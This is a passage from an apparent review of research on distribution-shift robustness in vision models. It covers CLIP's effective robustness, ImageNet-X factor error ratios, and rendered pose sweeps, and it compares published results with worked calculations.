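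Taori and colleagues also cut ImageNet down, keeping as little as a thirty-second of the images in each class, or as few as 125 of the 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models stayed on the line relating the two. This is good evidence about random subsets of ImageNet but weaker evidence about web-scale collections, and they allow that dataset size might begin to matter once ordinary accuracy nears its ceiling.

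Pretraining on another dataset had mixed effects in Miller and colleagues' experiments. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on those photographs. On satellite images, pretraining raised accuracy but left models on the same line. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that ImageNet's variety of camera angles helps with cameras in new positions and helps less with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

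CLIP's advantage was much larger. It loses about 6 points on ImageNetV2, while typical ImageNet models lose about 12. Fang and colleagues examined CLIP's images, captions, prompts and loss function separately to find out why.

To test whether captions improve robustness, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one model on the photographs and this text, using CLIP's method, and another with the same vision network on the photographs and their class labels. The caption-trained model reached 31.5% on ImageNet and the label-trained one 48.7%, but on most shifted tests both kinds of model followed roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to shifted accuracy. Starting from the text encoder that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs raised accuracy but did not move the model above that line.

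A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions. Training a CLIP-style model on this dataset does produce effective robustness. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the photographs alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photographs whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name, using that name as the label. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full text. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, although the method used no language model.

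Prompts and the loss function explained little of the effective robustness. Across more than a hundred combinations of class names and templates, including templates made of random words, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by as much as mixing in random guesses would have at the same accuracy. Networks trained on ImageNet with losses similar to CLIP's showed almost no effective robustness. That left the choice of training images as the main cause. Fang and colleagues did not test data size themselves and relied on subset experiments by Taori, Miller and their colleagues to rule it out. The models Fang and colleagues trained were also weaker than CLIP (the caption-trained one scored 9.1% on ObjectNet), so they could have missed an effect that appears only in stronger models.

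*Quality Not Quantity* compares six sources of captioned images, using at most 15 million pairs in most runs. Each source produced its own line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted tests, and no source was best on every shifted test. Shutterstock, a stock-photo site, did best on sketches. RedCaps, a collection of images from 350 Reddit forums, gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, possibly because forum members post snapshots of their own belongings. Such snapshots resemble ObjectNet's photographs of household objects more than stock photographs do, but the comparison does not test this explanation.

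Mixing sources diluted the robustness benefit of the better one. Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell between the lines for the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs put models on nearly the same intermediate line, so doubling the data did not make up for the weaker source. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

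### Whether the baseline is fair

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) object that these comparisons measure ordinary accuracy on ImageNet even for models that never trained on it. Such a model tends to score lower on ImageNet than on images like its own training data. This lowers the accuracy predicted for it on shifted images, which makes it appear more robust.

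A model's effective robustness can depend on which test is treated as the ordinary one. In an invented example, one model is trained on ImageNet and another on web photographs. Each scores 85% on a test of the kind it trained on, 76% on the other kind and 64% on a shifted test. The line used earlier predicts a shifted score of 64% for a model that scores 85% on the ordinary test, and 51% for one that scores 76%. If ImageNet is the ordinary test, the web model has 13 points of effective robustness and the ImageNet model has none. If web photographs are the ordinary test and the same line applies, the result is reversed.

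Shi and colleagues found this kind of reversal in real models. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, and the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when it was a held-out part of YFCC. As a remedy, they predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary tests at once:

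logit(shifted) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on test 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on test 2) + b.

Shi and colleagues predict accuracy on the shifted test from two ordinary tests, so they fit a plane instead of a line. They first tried this on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both, with a re-collected version of CIFAR-10 as the shifted test. The ImageNet models averaged 3.9 points of effective robustness when CIFAR-10 was the only ordinary test. Adding ImageNet as the second lowered that average to 0.6 and the typical prediction error from 2.2 points to 0.95. They report that the apparent gains of CLIP-style models also shrink under the new measure. But their YFCC test is less reliable than ImageNet because software assigned its labels by matching captions to class names.

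The objection matters most to people who take effective robustness as a sign of a better learning method. *Quality Not Quantity* defends the older definition by arguing that a robust model should score equally well on two related tests if humans do, whatever the model trained on. By that standard, a model that does well on ObjectNet because it has seen more varied photographs still counts as robust. Shi's measure is narrower. It compares a model's accuracy with what would be expected from how well the model handles images like its own training data. A model's accuracy on overturned chairs is the same under either measure, and both are compatible with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the difference comes from the training images.

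### Test images and their lookalikes in the training data

A web collection may contain pictures very similar to those in the test. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed such pictures to test whether they explain CLIP's performance. They started with about 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the closest ImageNet training image, measured by distance between CLIP's image vectors, and removed every LAION image that was closer to the test image than that. The remaining collection was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. They then trained a CLIP model from scratch on each reduced collection and tested it zero-shot.

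| LAION images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 44.0% |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 44.1% |
| Closest to ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 68.8% | 50.1% | 43.7% |
| Closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. Removing the closest drawings lowered the model's score by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. The line through ImageNet-trained models predicts roughly 14% at the same ordinary accuracy, so about 30 points of effective robustness remained.

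Removing the training images closest to ObjectNet lowered CLIP's score on it by 0.3 points. Scores varied by more than that between runs that removed images for unrelated tests, which scored up to 45.3%. Near-copies therefore don't explain CLIP's ObjectNet score. But LAION was hardly closer to ObjectNet than ImageNet already was, so the 266,025 deleted images made up only 0.13% of the collection. Many photographs of overturned or oddly placed objects could have stayed in the training set because no single one was close enough to a test photograph.

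*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, addresses this weakness for drawings and paintings. It found that at least 6.4% of the most heavily reduced collection, or about 12 million images, still consisted of sketches, paintings and similar renditions. The earlier filtering had removed only the drawings most like the test drawings, which left many others, including drawings of the same kinds of objects. The group therefore labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and built a collection of 57 million images, almost all photographs. CLIP models trained on it did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that training images of the same style explain a significant part of CLIP's performance on renditions, and that web-scale training gives an "illusion"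 of generalising to new styles.

This weakens the earlier result for sketches, but ObjectNet contains only photographs, and gains on it could still come largely from training images with the same unusual poses and settings. Neither study tested this by removing all such images, such as photographs of objects on their sides or of frying pans in bedrooms, and training again.

### Scaling laws for a robustness average

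*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* tracks error against training compute for two training methods. One is standard CLIP and the other is MaMMUT, which also learns to write the caption of each image. The shifted tests are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ImageNet-A (photographs that an older model misclassified). For average error over the five, as for ordinary ImageNet error, the fitted curve has the form

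error = A × (C + B)^(−α) + E,

where C is compute and E is the error that remains however much compute is added. All the models behind the robustness curves trained on the same collection of 1.4 billion image-text pairs. Error fell with compute for both methods. CLIP did better in small runs and MaMMUT in large ones, on the robustness average as well as on ImageNet.

These curves support the accuracy claim, but they show raw error, not effective robustness. ImageNet error falls along with the average, so the accuracy line alone would predict much of the improvement. Compute combines model size with the number of examples processed, and each point is the best result for its budget, so the curves don't separate the effects of the two. Averaging five tests also hides differences between them. An average gain of 10 points could come from gains of 25 points on each of the two rendition tests and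 none on ObjectNet.

The same work compares CLIP's loss with that of SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, on identical data and finds that SigLIP scales similarly or slightly worse on ImageNet. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that the images matter more than the choice between similar losses, although MaMMUT's lead shows that a larger change in the training task can help.

### What a difference between two accuracies leaves out

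Effective robustness compares two overall accuracy figures, and different patterns of mistakes can produce the same figures. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies tests in which each altered image has a clean original. For each pair, a model can be right both times, go from right to wrong (a harmful flip), go from wrong to right (a correction), repeat the same wrong answer, or give two different wrong answers. The drop in accuracy equals the share of harmful flips minus the share of corrections.

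Model C in the invented example fell from 76% to 70%. In a paired test, that drop could mean that 6% of the images flipped from right to wrong and none flipped from wrong to right. It could also mean that 20% flipped from right to wrong and 14% from wrong to right. In the second case, the model's answers would depend much more on the change, although its accuracy, gap and effective robustness would be the same.

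Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in confidence. Suppose a robot acts only when its vision model is at least 80% confident. If confidence in the correct label falls from 90% to 60%, the answer is still correct, so accuracy doesn't change, but the robot stops acting. Wei and colleagues show that even a full count of the five outcomes isn't always enough to tell whether the model lost confidence in a correct answer or became confident in a wrong one. Telling which happened then requires the record for each image.

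Those records can also help predict which images will fail. Across 44 classifiers, Wei and colleagues ranked correctly classified images by the average probability that the model gave the true class after digital corruption, then re-photographed the images from a screen or a print under mild conditions. The 20% of images with the lowest averages included 67% of the screen failures and 45% of the print failures, compared with 58% and 36% when they ranked images by the model's confidence on the clean image. These alterations affect image quality, not pose or background. The method also can't be applied to ObjectNet as it stands, because ObjectNet has no matching photograph of each object in a familiar pose and room.

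### Which kind of scale gets the credit

In Miller and colleagues' experiments, larger models had higher accuracy under shift but not higher effective robustness, because they stayed on the line. Size could still raise effective robustness as measured against ImageNet-trained models. When ImageNet and ObjectNet scores are converted to logits, the four SigLIP 2 models that differ mainly in size lie close to a line of their own, with a slope of about 2.3. If the line through ImageNet-trained models is less steep, the larger SigLIP 2 models rise further above it, even though size only moves them along a line set by their data and training method.

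The evidence on data size is similar but covers a narrower range. More images of the same kind raised accuracy without changing the line, both in the ImageNet subsets and when the YFCC and LAION mixture doubled to 30 million pairs. No experiment here tests whether this holds for billions of images.

The evidence for improving effective robustness is strongest for data composition. Changing the source of the images shifted the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift, even when the number of image-text pairs and the training method stayed fixed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' follow-up identifies training images in the style of the test as one contributing factor. The corresponding factor for ObjectNet is still unknown, and effective robustness there, like accuracy, combines the effects of pose, room and viewpoint in a single number.

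## Photographs labelled by factor: which failures persist

ObjectNet varies pose, room and viewpoint together, and published scores rarely separate their effects. Another approach is to have people record what is unusual about each photograph in an existing dataset. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) does this for 12,000 ImageNet training images and all 50,000 validation images, on which researchers usually report accuracy.

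### How people labelled the photographs

The annotators saw each photograph beside three *prototypes* of its class, because it is hard to say what is unusual about a photograph without others to compare it with. The prototypes were the photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence. The choice of prototypes probably depends little on ResNet-50 in particular, since 115 more accurate models classified 99.4% of them correctly on average.

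For each photograph, one trained annotator ticked which of sixteen factors set it apart from the prototypes and described the difference in words. Pose covers both the object's posture and its position in the frame. Partial view means the frame cuts off part of the object, while object blocking and person blocking mean another object or a person is in front of it. Texture covers cases like a shorn sheep, and subcategory covers unusual types within a class, such as a minivan among cars. The other factors include background, colour, shape, lighting and size in the frame.

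Annotators ticked pose for 39,862 of the 50,000 photographs and background for 35,467, since two photographs rarely share the same pose or background. To find each photograph's main difference, software compared its written description with the ticked factors and chose the closest match as the *top factor*. Pose was the top factor for 15,031 photographs, background for 14,743, and object blocking for only 80.

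### Working out an error ratio

The error ratio for a factor is

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on photographs with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy).

A ratio of 1 means that the model misclassifies photographs with the factor as often as photographs overall, and a ratio of 2 means twice as often. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues use a vision transformer (ViT) with 84% accuracy as their example, so its overall error rate is 16%. The PyPI page for the dataset's software, *ImagenetX*, lists the model's ratios as 2.04 for texture and 0.74 for pose. Multiplying each by 16% gives error rates of about 33% for photographs with an unusual texture and 12% for those whose main difference is pose.

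A factor with a high ratio can still account for few mistakes. Texture is the top factor in 283 photographs, so an error rate of 33% comes to about 93 mistakes, whereas a 12% error rate on the pose photographs comes to about 1,800. Of all the ViT's mistakes on photographs with a top factor, roughly 35% fall under background, 24% under pose and 1% under texture.

The same page also gives ratios for ResNet-50, SimCLR and DINO. ResNet-50 and SimCLR are convolutional networks, while DINO and the ViT are transformers. SimCLR and DINO are self-supervised, and ResNet-50 and the ViT learned from labels.

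| Top factor | Photographs | ResNet-50 | SimCLR | DINO | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 15,031 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Partial view | 640 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| Background | 14,743 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| Smaller in frame | 1,449 | 1.50 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.64 |
| Object blocking | 80 | 1.92 | 1.76 | 1.93 | 1.99 |
| Person blocking | 60 | 2.17 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 1.94 |
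| Subcategory | 586 | 2.11 | 1.62 | 1.95 | 2.02 |
| Texture | 283 | 2.39 | 2.06 | 2.15 | 2.04 |

### The same weak spots in most models

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues studied 2,200 models and found much the same ranking of factors throughout. Texture, subcategory and the blocking factors had the highest ratios, and pose had the lowest. They compared models trained on ImageNet labels, on more data, without labels (self-supervised), and with methods meant to improve robustness. The four groups were broadly alike, though self-supervised models were slightly better on texture, object blocking and several other factors, and models trained on more data were better on person blocking.

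They also plotted accuracy on each factor against overall accuracy for 209 models, most of them convolutional and from the collection that Taori and colleagues had tested. Overall accuracy predicted accuracy on each factor well. Models trained on larger datasets scored higher across the factors, while the robustness methods made no significant difference. Accuracy on every factor must rise to some extent as overall accuracy approaches 100%, because the labelled photographs are the ImageNet test images.

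*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) lists an average ImageNet-X ratio for each size of four model families. To show whether size alone changes the pattern, the table below pairs models of different sizes that share a training method and a dataset. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. The last column, calculated here from the other two, is the average error rate across the factors.

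| Model | Learned from | Parameters | Overall error | Average error ratio | Average error across factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny | labels | 29 million | 17.1% | 1.48 | 25.3% |
| ConvNeXt Huge | labels | 350 million | 13.0% | 1.50 | 19.5% |
| ViT Small | labels | 22 million | 16.9% | 1.46 | 24.7% |
| ViT Huge | labels | 632 million | 12.8% | 1.50 | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt Large | captions | 198 million | 24.8% | 1.26 | 31.2% |
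| ConvNeXt Huge | captions | 350 million | 21.4% | 1.32 | 28.2% |
| ViT Large | captions | 304 million | 25.2% | 1.33 | 33.5% |
| ViT Huge | captions | 632 million | 22.7% | 1.31 | 29.7% |

In the first pair, a twelvefold increase in size cuts overall error by 24% and average error across the factors by 23%. The other pairs are similar. Larger models make fewer mistakes on atypical photographs, but only roughly in proportion to their overall improvement. The factor averages are rough because they weight the 60 photographs labelled person blocking as heavily as the 15,031 labelled pose.

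Vishniakov and colleagues conclude that CLIP-style models make fewer mistakes relative to their ImageNet accuracy. The ratio of average error across the factors to overall error is 1.19 for their smallest caption-trained ViT and 1.45 for a label-trained ViT of the same size. But the caption-trained model's overall error is 33.0%, against 14.5% for the label-trained model, so its average error across the factors is about 39%, nearly double the other model's 21%. The label-trained model is therefore the better choice of the two for atypical photographs, despite its higher ratio.

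### Augmentation helps some factors and harms others

Data augmentation means altering training images at random, for example by cropping them. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 repeatedly, changing only the random seed and the strength of one augmentation.

Heavier cropping lowered the error ratios for pose and partial view, as one might expect when a model trains on fragments of objects, but raised them for subcategory, background and small objects. Random colour changes helped with unusual colours and dark images but raised the ratio for pose. The effects on pose were small. In the charts of the conference version (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023), the pose ratio stays between roughly 0.70 and 0.78 as cropping varies, and between roughly 0.78 and 0.82 as colour changes vary.

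Blurring the training images had larger effects. The ratio for texture fell substantially, while the ratio for pose rose. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues attribute the fall for texture to the model relying on other features once blur had removed the texture. However, the strongest blur went beyond normal practice, and a model that got worse at everything would produce a similar pattern. If overall error rises far enough, every ratio moves towards 1, which lowers high ratios such as texture and raises low ones such as pose. The cropping result is harder to explain this way, because cropping lowered the ratio for pose even though it was already below 1.

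### Effective robustness for each factor

The 2022 comparisons included few models trained on captions. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP-style models, and 44 that had received further training on ImageNet, with 127 ImageNet models that had not learned from captions. It used the ten factors with enough photographs, which are also the ten most common top factors.

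Their measure applies the accuracy line to one factor at a time:

probit(accuracy on the factor) = w × probit(overall accuracy) + b.

Overall accuracy is measured on all of ImageNet-X. The lines come from robust regression, which limits the influence of outlying models. A model's *factor-level effective robustness* is its accuracy on the factor minus the accuracy the line predicts from its overall accuracy.

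CLIP-style models did better than the other models on six factors: subcategory, smaller, colour, shape, texture and larger. They did worse on pose and partial view and about the same on background. Tu and colleagues draw no conclusion about the tenth factor, pattern. They present the results as scatter plots, which show the direction of each difference but not its average size in points.

Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Each photograph has at most one top factor, so the average of the factor accuracies, weighted by group size, is close to the overall accuracy. If two models have the same overall accuracy, one can't be better on every factor. The six factors on which CLIP-style models did better contain about 9,300 photographs, while pose and partial view contain about 15,700. If a CLIP-style model leads by 5 points on those six and ties on everything else, it must trail by about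 3 points on pose and partial view. The deficit on pose is therefore relative to ImageNet models with the same overall accuracy, and CLIP-style models could still be highly accurate on turned objects.

The amount of cropping during training may also contribute. In the conference version of the work, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) speculate that augmentation had side effects in CLIP-style models, similar to the side effects Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had found. Heavy cropping helped ResNet-50 on pose and partial view, the two factors on which CLIP-style models lag. At least four of the CLIP-style models, however, trained on crops that kept 90% or more of the image. Tu and colleagues did not retrain any CLIP-style models with heavier cropping.

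The source of the training images also mattered. Models trained on LAION did better on shape than those trained on OpenAI's collection, but worse on pose and background. LAION subsets of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images produced the same line for each factor, consistent with the earlier experiments on overall accuracy.

Tu and colleagues also report accuracies for encoders of two sizes trained on several collections. "Average" is the mean over seven test sets, including ImageNet and ObjectNet.

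| Encoder | Training collection | Average | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 61% | 56% | 63% |
| B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 64% | 60% | 67% |
| B/16 | DFN, 2 billion | 70% | 66% | 73% |
| L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 68% | 64% | 70% |
| L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 72% | 66% | 72% |
| L/14 | DFN, 2 billion | 78% | 74% | 79% |

Trained on the same data, the larger encoder gains 6 to 8 points on shape. Using five times as much LAION data adds 2 to 4 points, and switching from LAION to DFN at 2 billion examples adds 6 to 8. The gains on colour and in average accuracy are similar, so none of the three changes seems to help shape or colour in particular. DFN's filter was trained on ImageNet, which may inflate DFN's advantage here.

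### Why a label is weaker evidence than a test

An ImageNet-X label records how a photograph differs from three others. ImageNet-X does not retest models on the same photograph with only that factor changed, so a sheep labelled for its texture, for example, may be hard to classify for some other reason.

A model may misclassify a photograph labelled with a factor because of the photograph's class rather than that factor. Photographs of dogs differ from their prototypes mostly in pose and background, while clothing and household appliances differ more in colour and pattern. Suppose that a model gets 90% of one class right and 70% of another, that the classes are equally common, and that texture does not affect its accuracy. If 80% of the photographs labelled "texture" come from the harder class, the model's error rate on them is 26%, against 20% overall, which gives texture an error ratio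 of 1.3.

Factors also occur together. "Subcategory" tends to appear with "shape", and "larger" with "partial view". The example on the annotation form shows a cow standing in water at a beach. The cow is small, partly out of frame and partly blocked, and its pose, colour and background are also unusual. Any mistake on that photograph counts towards a single top factor, which is chosen by software. The choice can be odd. The software assigned one photograph to "pose" although the annotator's explanation was "the bridge is brown".

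This sorting probably lowers the ratio for pose. Most photographs differ from their prototypes in pose, so pose is likely to be the top factor when nothing more striking is unusual. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues describe the ViT as robust to pose, but its ratio of 0.74 may be low mostly because the photographs sorted under pose are otherwise ordinary. Their pose changes, such as a dog facing left, are also far milder than ObjectNet's random rotations.

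The background label is just as broad. It covers both a cow in a different meadow and a cow on a beach, but only the beach would mislead a model that expects grass. Tu and colleagues suggest that abundant variation in the training images teaches models to give less weight to context, which would explain why the models' accuracy is stable on photographs with this label. They read the low accuracy on unusual shapes and textures as a sign of shortcuts, but the models may have seen few such objects in training, such as shorn sheep. Renders and edited photographs can separate these explanations better because they change one factor and leave the object alone.

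Ratios from small groups of photographs are uncertain. The ViT's ratio of 1.99 for object blocking comes from 80 photographs, so sampling error alone allows a true value from about 1.4 to 2.6. Agreement among 2,200 models does little to reduce this uncertainty, since they all classified the same 80 photographs. Wrong labels can also distort the results. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked ImageNet's original labels against later corrections and found that the labels were about as accurate on each factor as the best models. Some of the apparent weakness on texture or subcategory may therefore come from correct answers being scored as wrong.

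### Newer encoders and multimodal models

Tu and colleagues appear to have published the most recent results on photographs labelled by factor. The newest encoders they tested include SigLIP, and no ImageNet-X results seem to exist for SigLIP 2, DINOv3 or the Perception Encoder. Producing them would take little work, because the public software needs only a file of each model's predictions and their probabilities.

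The closest evidence for multimodal language models comes from generated images. Tu and colleagues tested LLaVA, which passes the output of a CLIP-style encoder to a language model, on ImageNet-D, whose images have unusual backgrounds, materials or textures. Each question offered the true class and the three wrong classes that either ResNet-50 or CLIP had rated most plausible. With ResNet-50's wrong options, CLIP scored 92% on materials and 95% on textures, and the best LLaVA version with the same encoder scored 89% and 91%. With CLIP's wrong options, CLIP's accuracy fell to 13–14%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while LLaVA scored 57% on backgrounds, 45% on materials and 42% on textures. Much of LLaVA's lead in the second test arises because the wrong options were selected to be hard for CLIP, so the two tests don't show a general benefit from adding a language model.

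More recent work on multimodal models mostly tests them on altered images. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, changed the lighting and added motion blur and compression, and found that larger models did not always beat smaller ones. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) calls natural changes such as illumination a critical gap in testing these models. Neither paper breaks down mistakes on ordinary photographs by pose, background and occlusion.

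Running the newest encoders on ImageNet-X would be most informative about the common factors, because the rarer ones have too few photographs. Object blocking, for example, has 80. A model with 89% accuracy and an error ratio of 2 on that factor would make only about 18 mistakes, too few for a reliable comparison with a slightly better model.

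## Viewpoint and pose: recognition as an object turns

Computer graphics can isolate pose, which neither ImageNet-X nor ObjectNet does. A researcher renders a 3D model of a chair many times, changing its rotation but keeping the camera, background and lighting fixed. The resulting series of images is called a *pose sweep*. If a vision model names the upright chair but not the same chair on its side, the rotation caused the mistake.

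*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested two ImageNet networks, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, on rendered objects in different poses. Both networks misclassified most of the poses it explored, according to Abbas and Deny (2022), who reuse its rendering method in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*. Abbas and Deny start each object upright and turn it about one axis at a time. Yaw swivels it like an office chair, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways.

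Rotating an object changes its outline, its shading and which surfaces face the camera, all together. When a mug's handle points away from the camera, the part most useful for recognizing the mug is hidden, so a pose gap partly reflects self-occlusion. Renders also look different from photographs, and a model may do badly on them in any pose. A low score on rotated renders therefore means little without a baseline score on unrotated renders of the same 3D objects.

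### Trouble with pose or trouble with renders

*Objaverse* provides such a baseline for about 47,000 of its objects, in 1,156 categories. It rendered each object from 12 random orientations on a plain background and used CLIP-style models to classify every image zero-shot. The first score is the share of all images classified correctly. The second is the share of objects classified correctly in at least one of their 12 images, which stands in for accuracy on a familiar view. The last column below, calculated from these two scores, is the share of views a model classifies correctly among the objects it gets right at least once.

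| Training pairs | Encoder | All views | At least one of 12 | Difference (points) | Views right, recognised objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million | L/14 | 29.1% | 52.3% | 23.2 | 56% |
| LAION, 400 million | B/32 | 24.1% | 46.9% | 22.8 | 51% |
| LAION, 400 million | L/14 | 30.6% | 50.5% | 19.9 | 61% |
| LAION, 2 billion | B/32 | 27.0% | 50.3% | 23.3 | 54% |
| LAION, 2 billion | L/14 | 32.9% | 52.1% | 19.2 | 63% |
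| LAION, 2 billion | H/14 | 32.3% | 50.1% | 17.8 | 64% |

The L/14 encoder trained on 2 billion pairs classifies 32.9% of the images correctly. Another 19.2% show objects that it classifies correctly from at least one other angle, so those errors depend on the rotation. The remaining 47.9% show objects that it misclassifies from all 12 angles. General difficulty with the renders and the long list of categories seems to cause more than twice as many of this model's errors as pose does.

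That split is only approximate. A model that is unsure between similar categories will sometimes guess correctly in one of its 12 attempts, which makes pose look more important than it is. Pose can also look less important than it is, because some objects may never have appeared in a familiar position. If the orientations are uniformly random, the chance that at least one of an object's 12 views falls within 30 degrees of upright is only about 56%.

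Going from B/32 to L/14 raises the last column by 9 or 10 points, while using five times as much LAION data raises it by 2 or 3. L/14 also divides the image into finer patches (14 pixels across instead of 32), so the gain may not come entirely from the added parameters. H/14 is larger still, with the same patch size as L/14, but adds almost nothing.

### Pose gaps with a linear probe

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, rendered 2,700 objects from 54 classes in more than 7 million images. They fitted a linear probe to each frozen encoder using images in which pose, background, size, position and lighting colour had their usual values. They then tested it on new objects from the same classes, with those usual values and with one factor changed. Changing the pose caused the largest loss, 42.0 points on average over 11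 models.

They also *fine-tuned* each model, meaning they continued training all its weights on the new task. The table compares some of the results, with the last two columns calculated from the reported accuracies and gaps.

| Model | Method | Usual pose | Pose gap (points) | Changed pose | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | probe | 72.2% | 42.4 | 29.8% | 59% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | probe | 77.4% | 42.3 | 35.1% | 55% |
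| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21k | probe | 76.2% | 35.5 | 40.7% | 47% |
| MAE | probe | 21.1% | 13.8 | 7.3% | 65% |
| MAE | fine-tuned | 73.3% | 50.5 | 22.8% | 69% |
| CLIP | fine-tuned | 81.9% | 50.8 | 31.0% | 62% |

MAE (masked autoencoder) learns by reconstructing hidden patches of images. It has by far the smallest pose gap under a probe, but only because its accuracy on objects in their usual pose is so low. Changing the pose still removes 65% of that accuracy. When fine-tuning raises MAE's ordinary accuracy to 73.3%, its gap grows to 50.5 points, about the same as CLIP's.

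Despite its web-scale training data, CLIP has almost the same pose gap as the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of data size, but it does show that web-scale pretraining doesn't reliably remove the gap.

ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet-1k with about 14 million images, allows a closer comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues tested four designs trained on each dataset. With a probe, the average pose gap was 45.9 points for models trained on ImageNet-1k and 42.9 for those trained on ImageNet-21k. ResNet-50 improved by 6.8 points, while iBOT, a self-supervised vision transformer, did not improve. ImageNet-21k also covers many more classes, so even this comparison can't separate the effect of data size from that of data composition.

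The probe could be part of the problem, since it learned each class from objects in one pose. Zero-shot classification avoids this, but accuracy still fell by about half when pose varied. CLIP trained on 400 million pairs fell from 30.1% in the usual pose to 16.0%, and a version trained on 2 billion LAION pairs fell from 31.9% to 15.9%. The low scores in the usual pose suggest that the renders or class names were already difficult for both models, but five times as much training data did not improve accuracy on the changed poses.

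### Why one study found robustness and another brittleness

Abbas and Deny found a more encouraging result for large training sets. They tested 38 networks on 17 objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when nearly upright. Every network lost accuracy when the objects were turned, by 29.5 points on average. The smallest loss was 14.5 points, for Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million images. Networks trained on very large datasets mostly lost the least. CLIP was an exception, and Abbas and Deny note that it was not fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes.

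Two years later, in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) reported that the accuracy of five vision networks fell from 99.6% on upright objects to 67.1% on rotated ones. They concluded that training-set size made no difference, although all five were among the stronger networks from the earlier work.

| | Abbas and Deny | Ollikka and colleagues |
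|---|---|---|
| Objects | 17 | 51 |
| Rotation | one axis at a time in the main test | random, about three axes |
| Background | ordinary scenes or grey | none |
| Poses | all angles in the sweep | 51 that Noisy Student recognised, 45 that it missed |
| Possible answers | 1,000 ImageNet classes | the true class and one wrong class |
| Best vision network | Noisy Student, 14.5-point drop | SWAG, 29.9-point drop |

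Much of the disagreement comes from how Ollikka and colleagues chose their images. They used Noisy Student, the best network in the first study, to select poses and wrong answers, and therefore left it out of the comparison. They report that it fails on 14.5% of random poses, but the poses it missed make up 47% of their rotated images. The five networks averaged 80.0% accuracy on poses that Noisy Student recognised. On those it missed, they averaged 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If the missed poses had made up 14.5% of the set, the overall average would have been about 76%.

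That would still be a large drop from 99.6%, and choosing between two answers is usually much easier than choosing among 1,000. But the wrong answer was a class that Noisy Student had ranked highly for that image, and similar networks tend to make the same mistakes. Objects turned about all three axes are also harder to recognize than objects turned about one. In Abbas and Deny's own tests, the extra axes lowered networks' accuracy by a further 6 to 16.5 points.

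The claim about training-set size is more simply explained by the choice of networks. All five had trained on large datasets, ranging from ImageNet-21k to 3.6 billion Instagram images. None had trained on ImageNet-1k alone, so the test could not show the benefit that Abbas and Deny saw when they compared networks trained only on ImageNet-1k with networks trained on far more data. Both studies are consistent with large datasets reducing the pose gap but leaving much of it.

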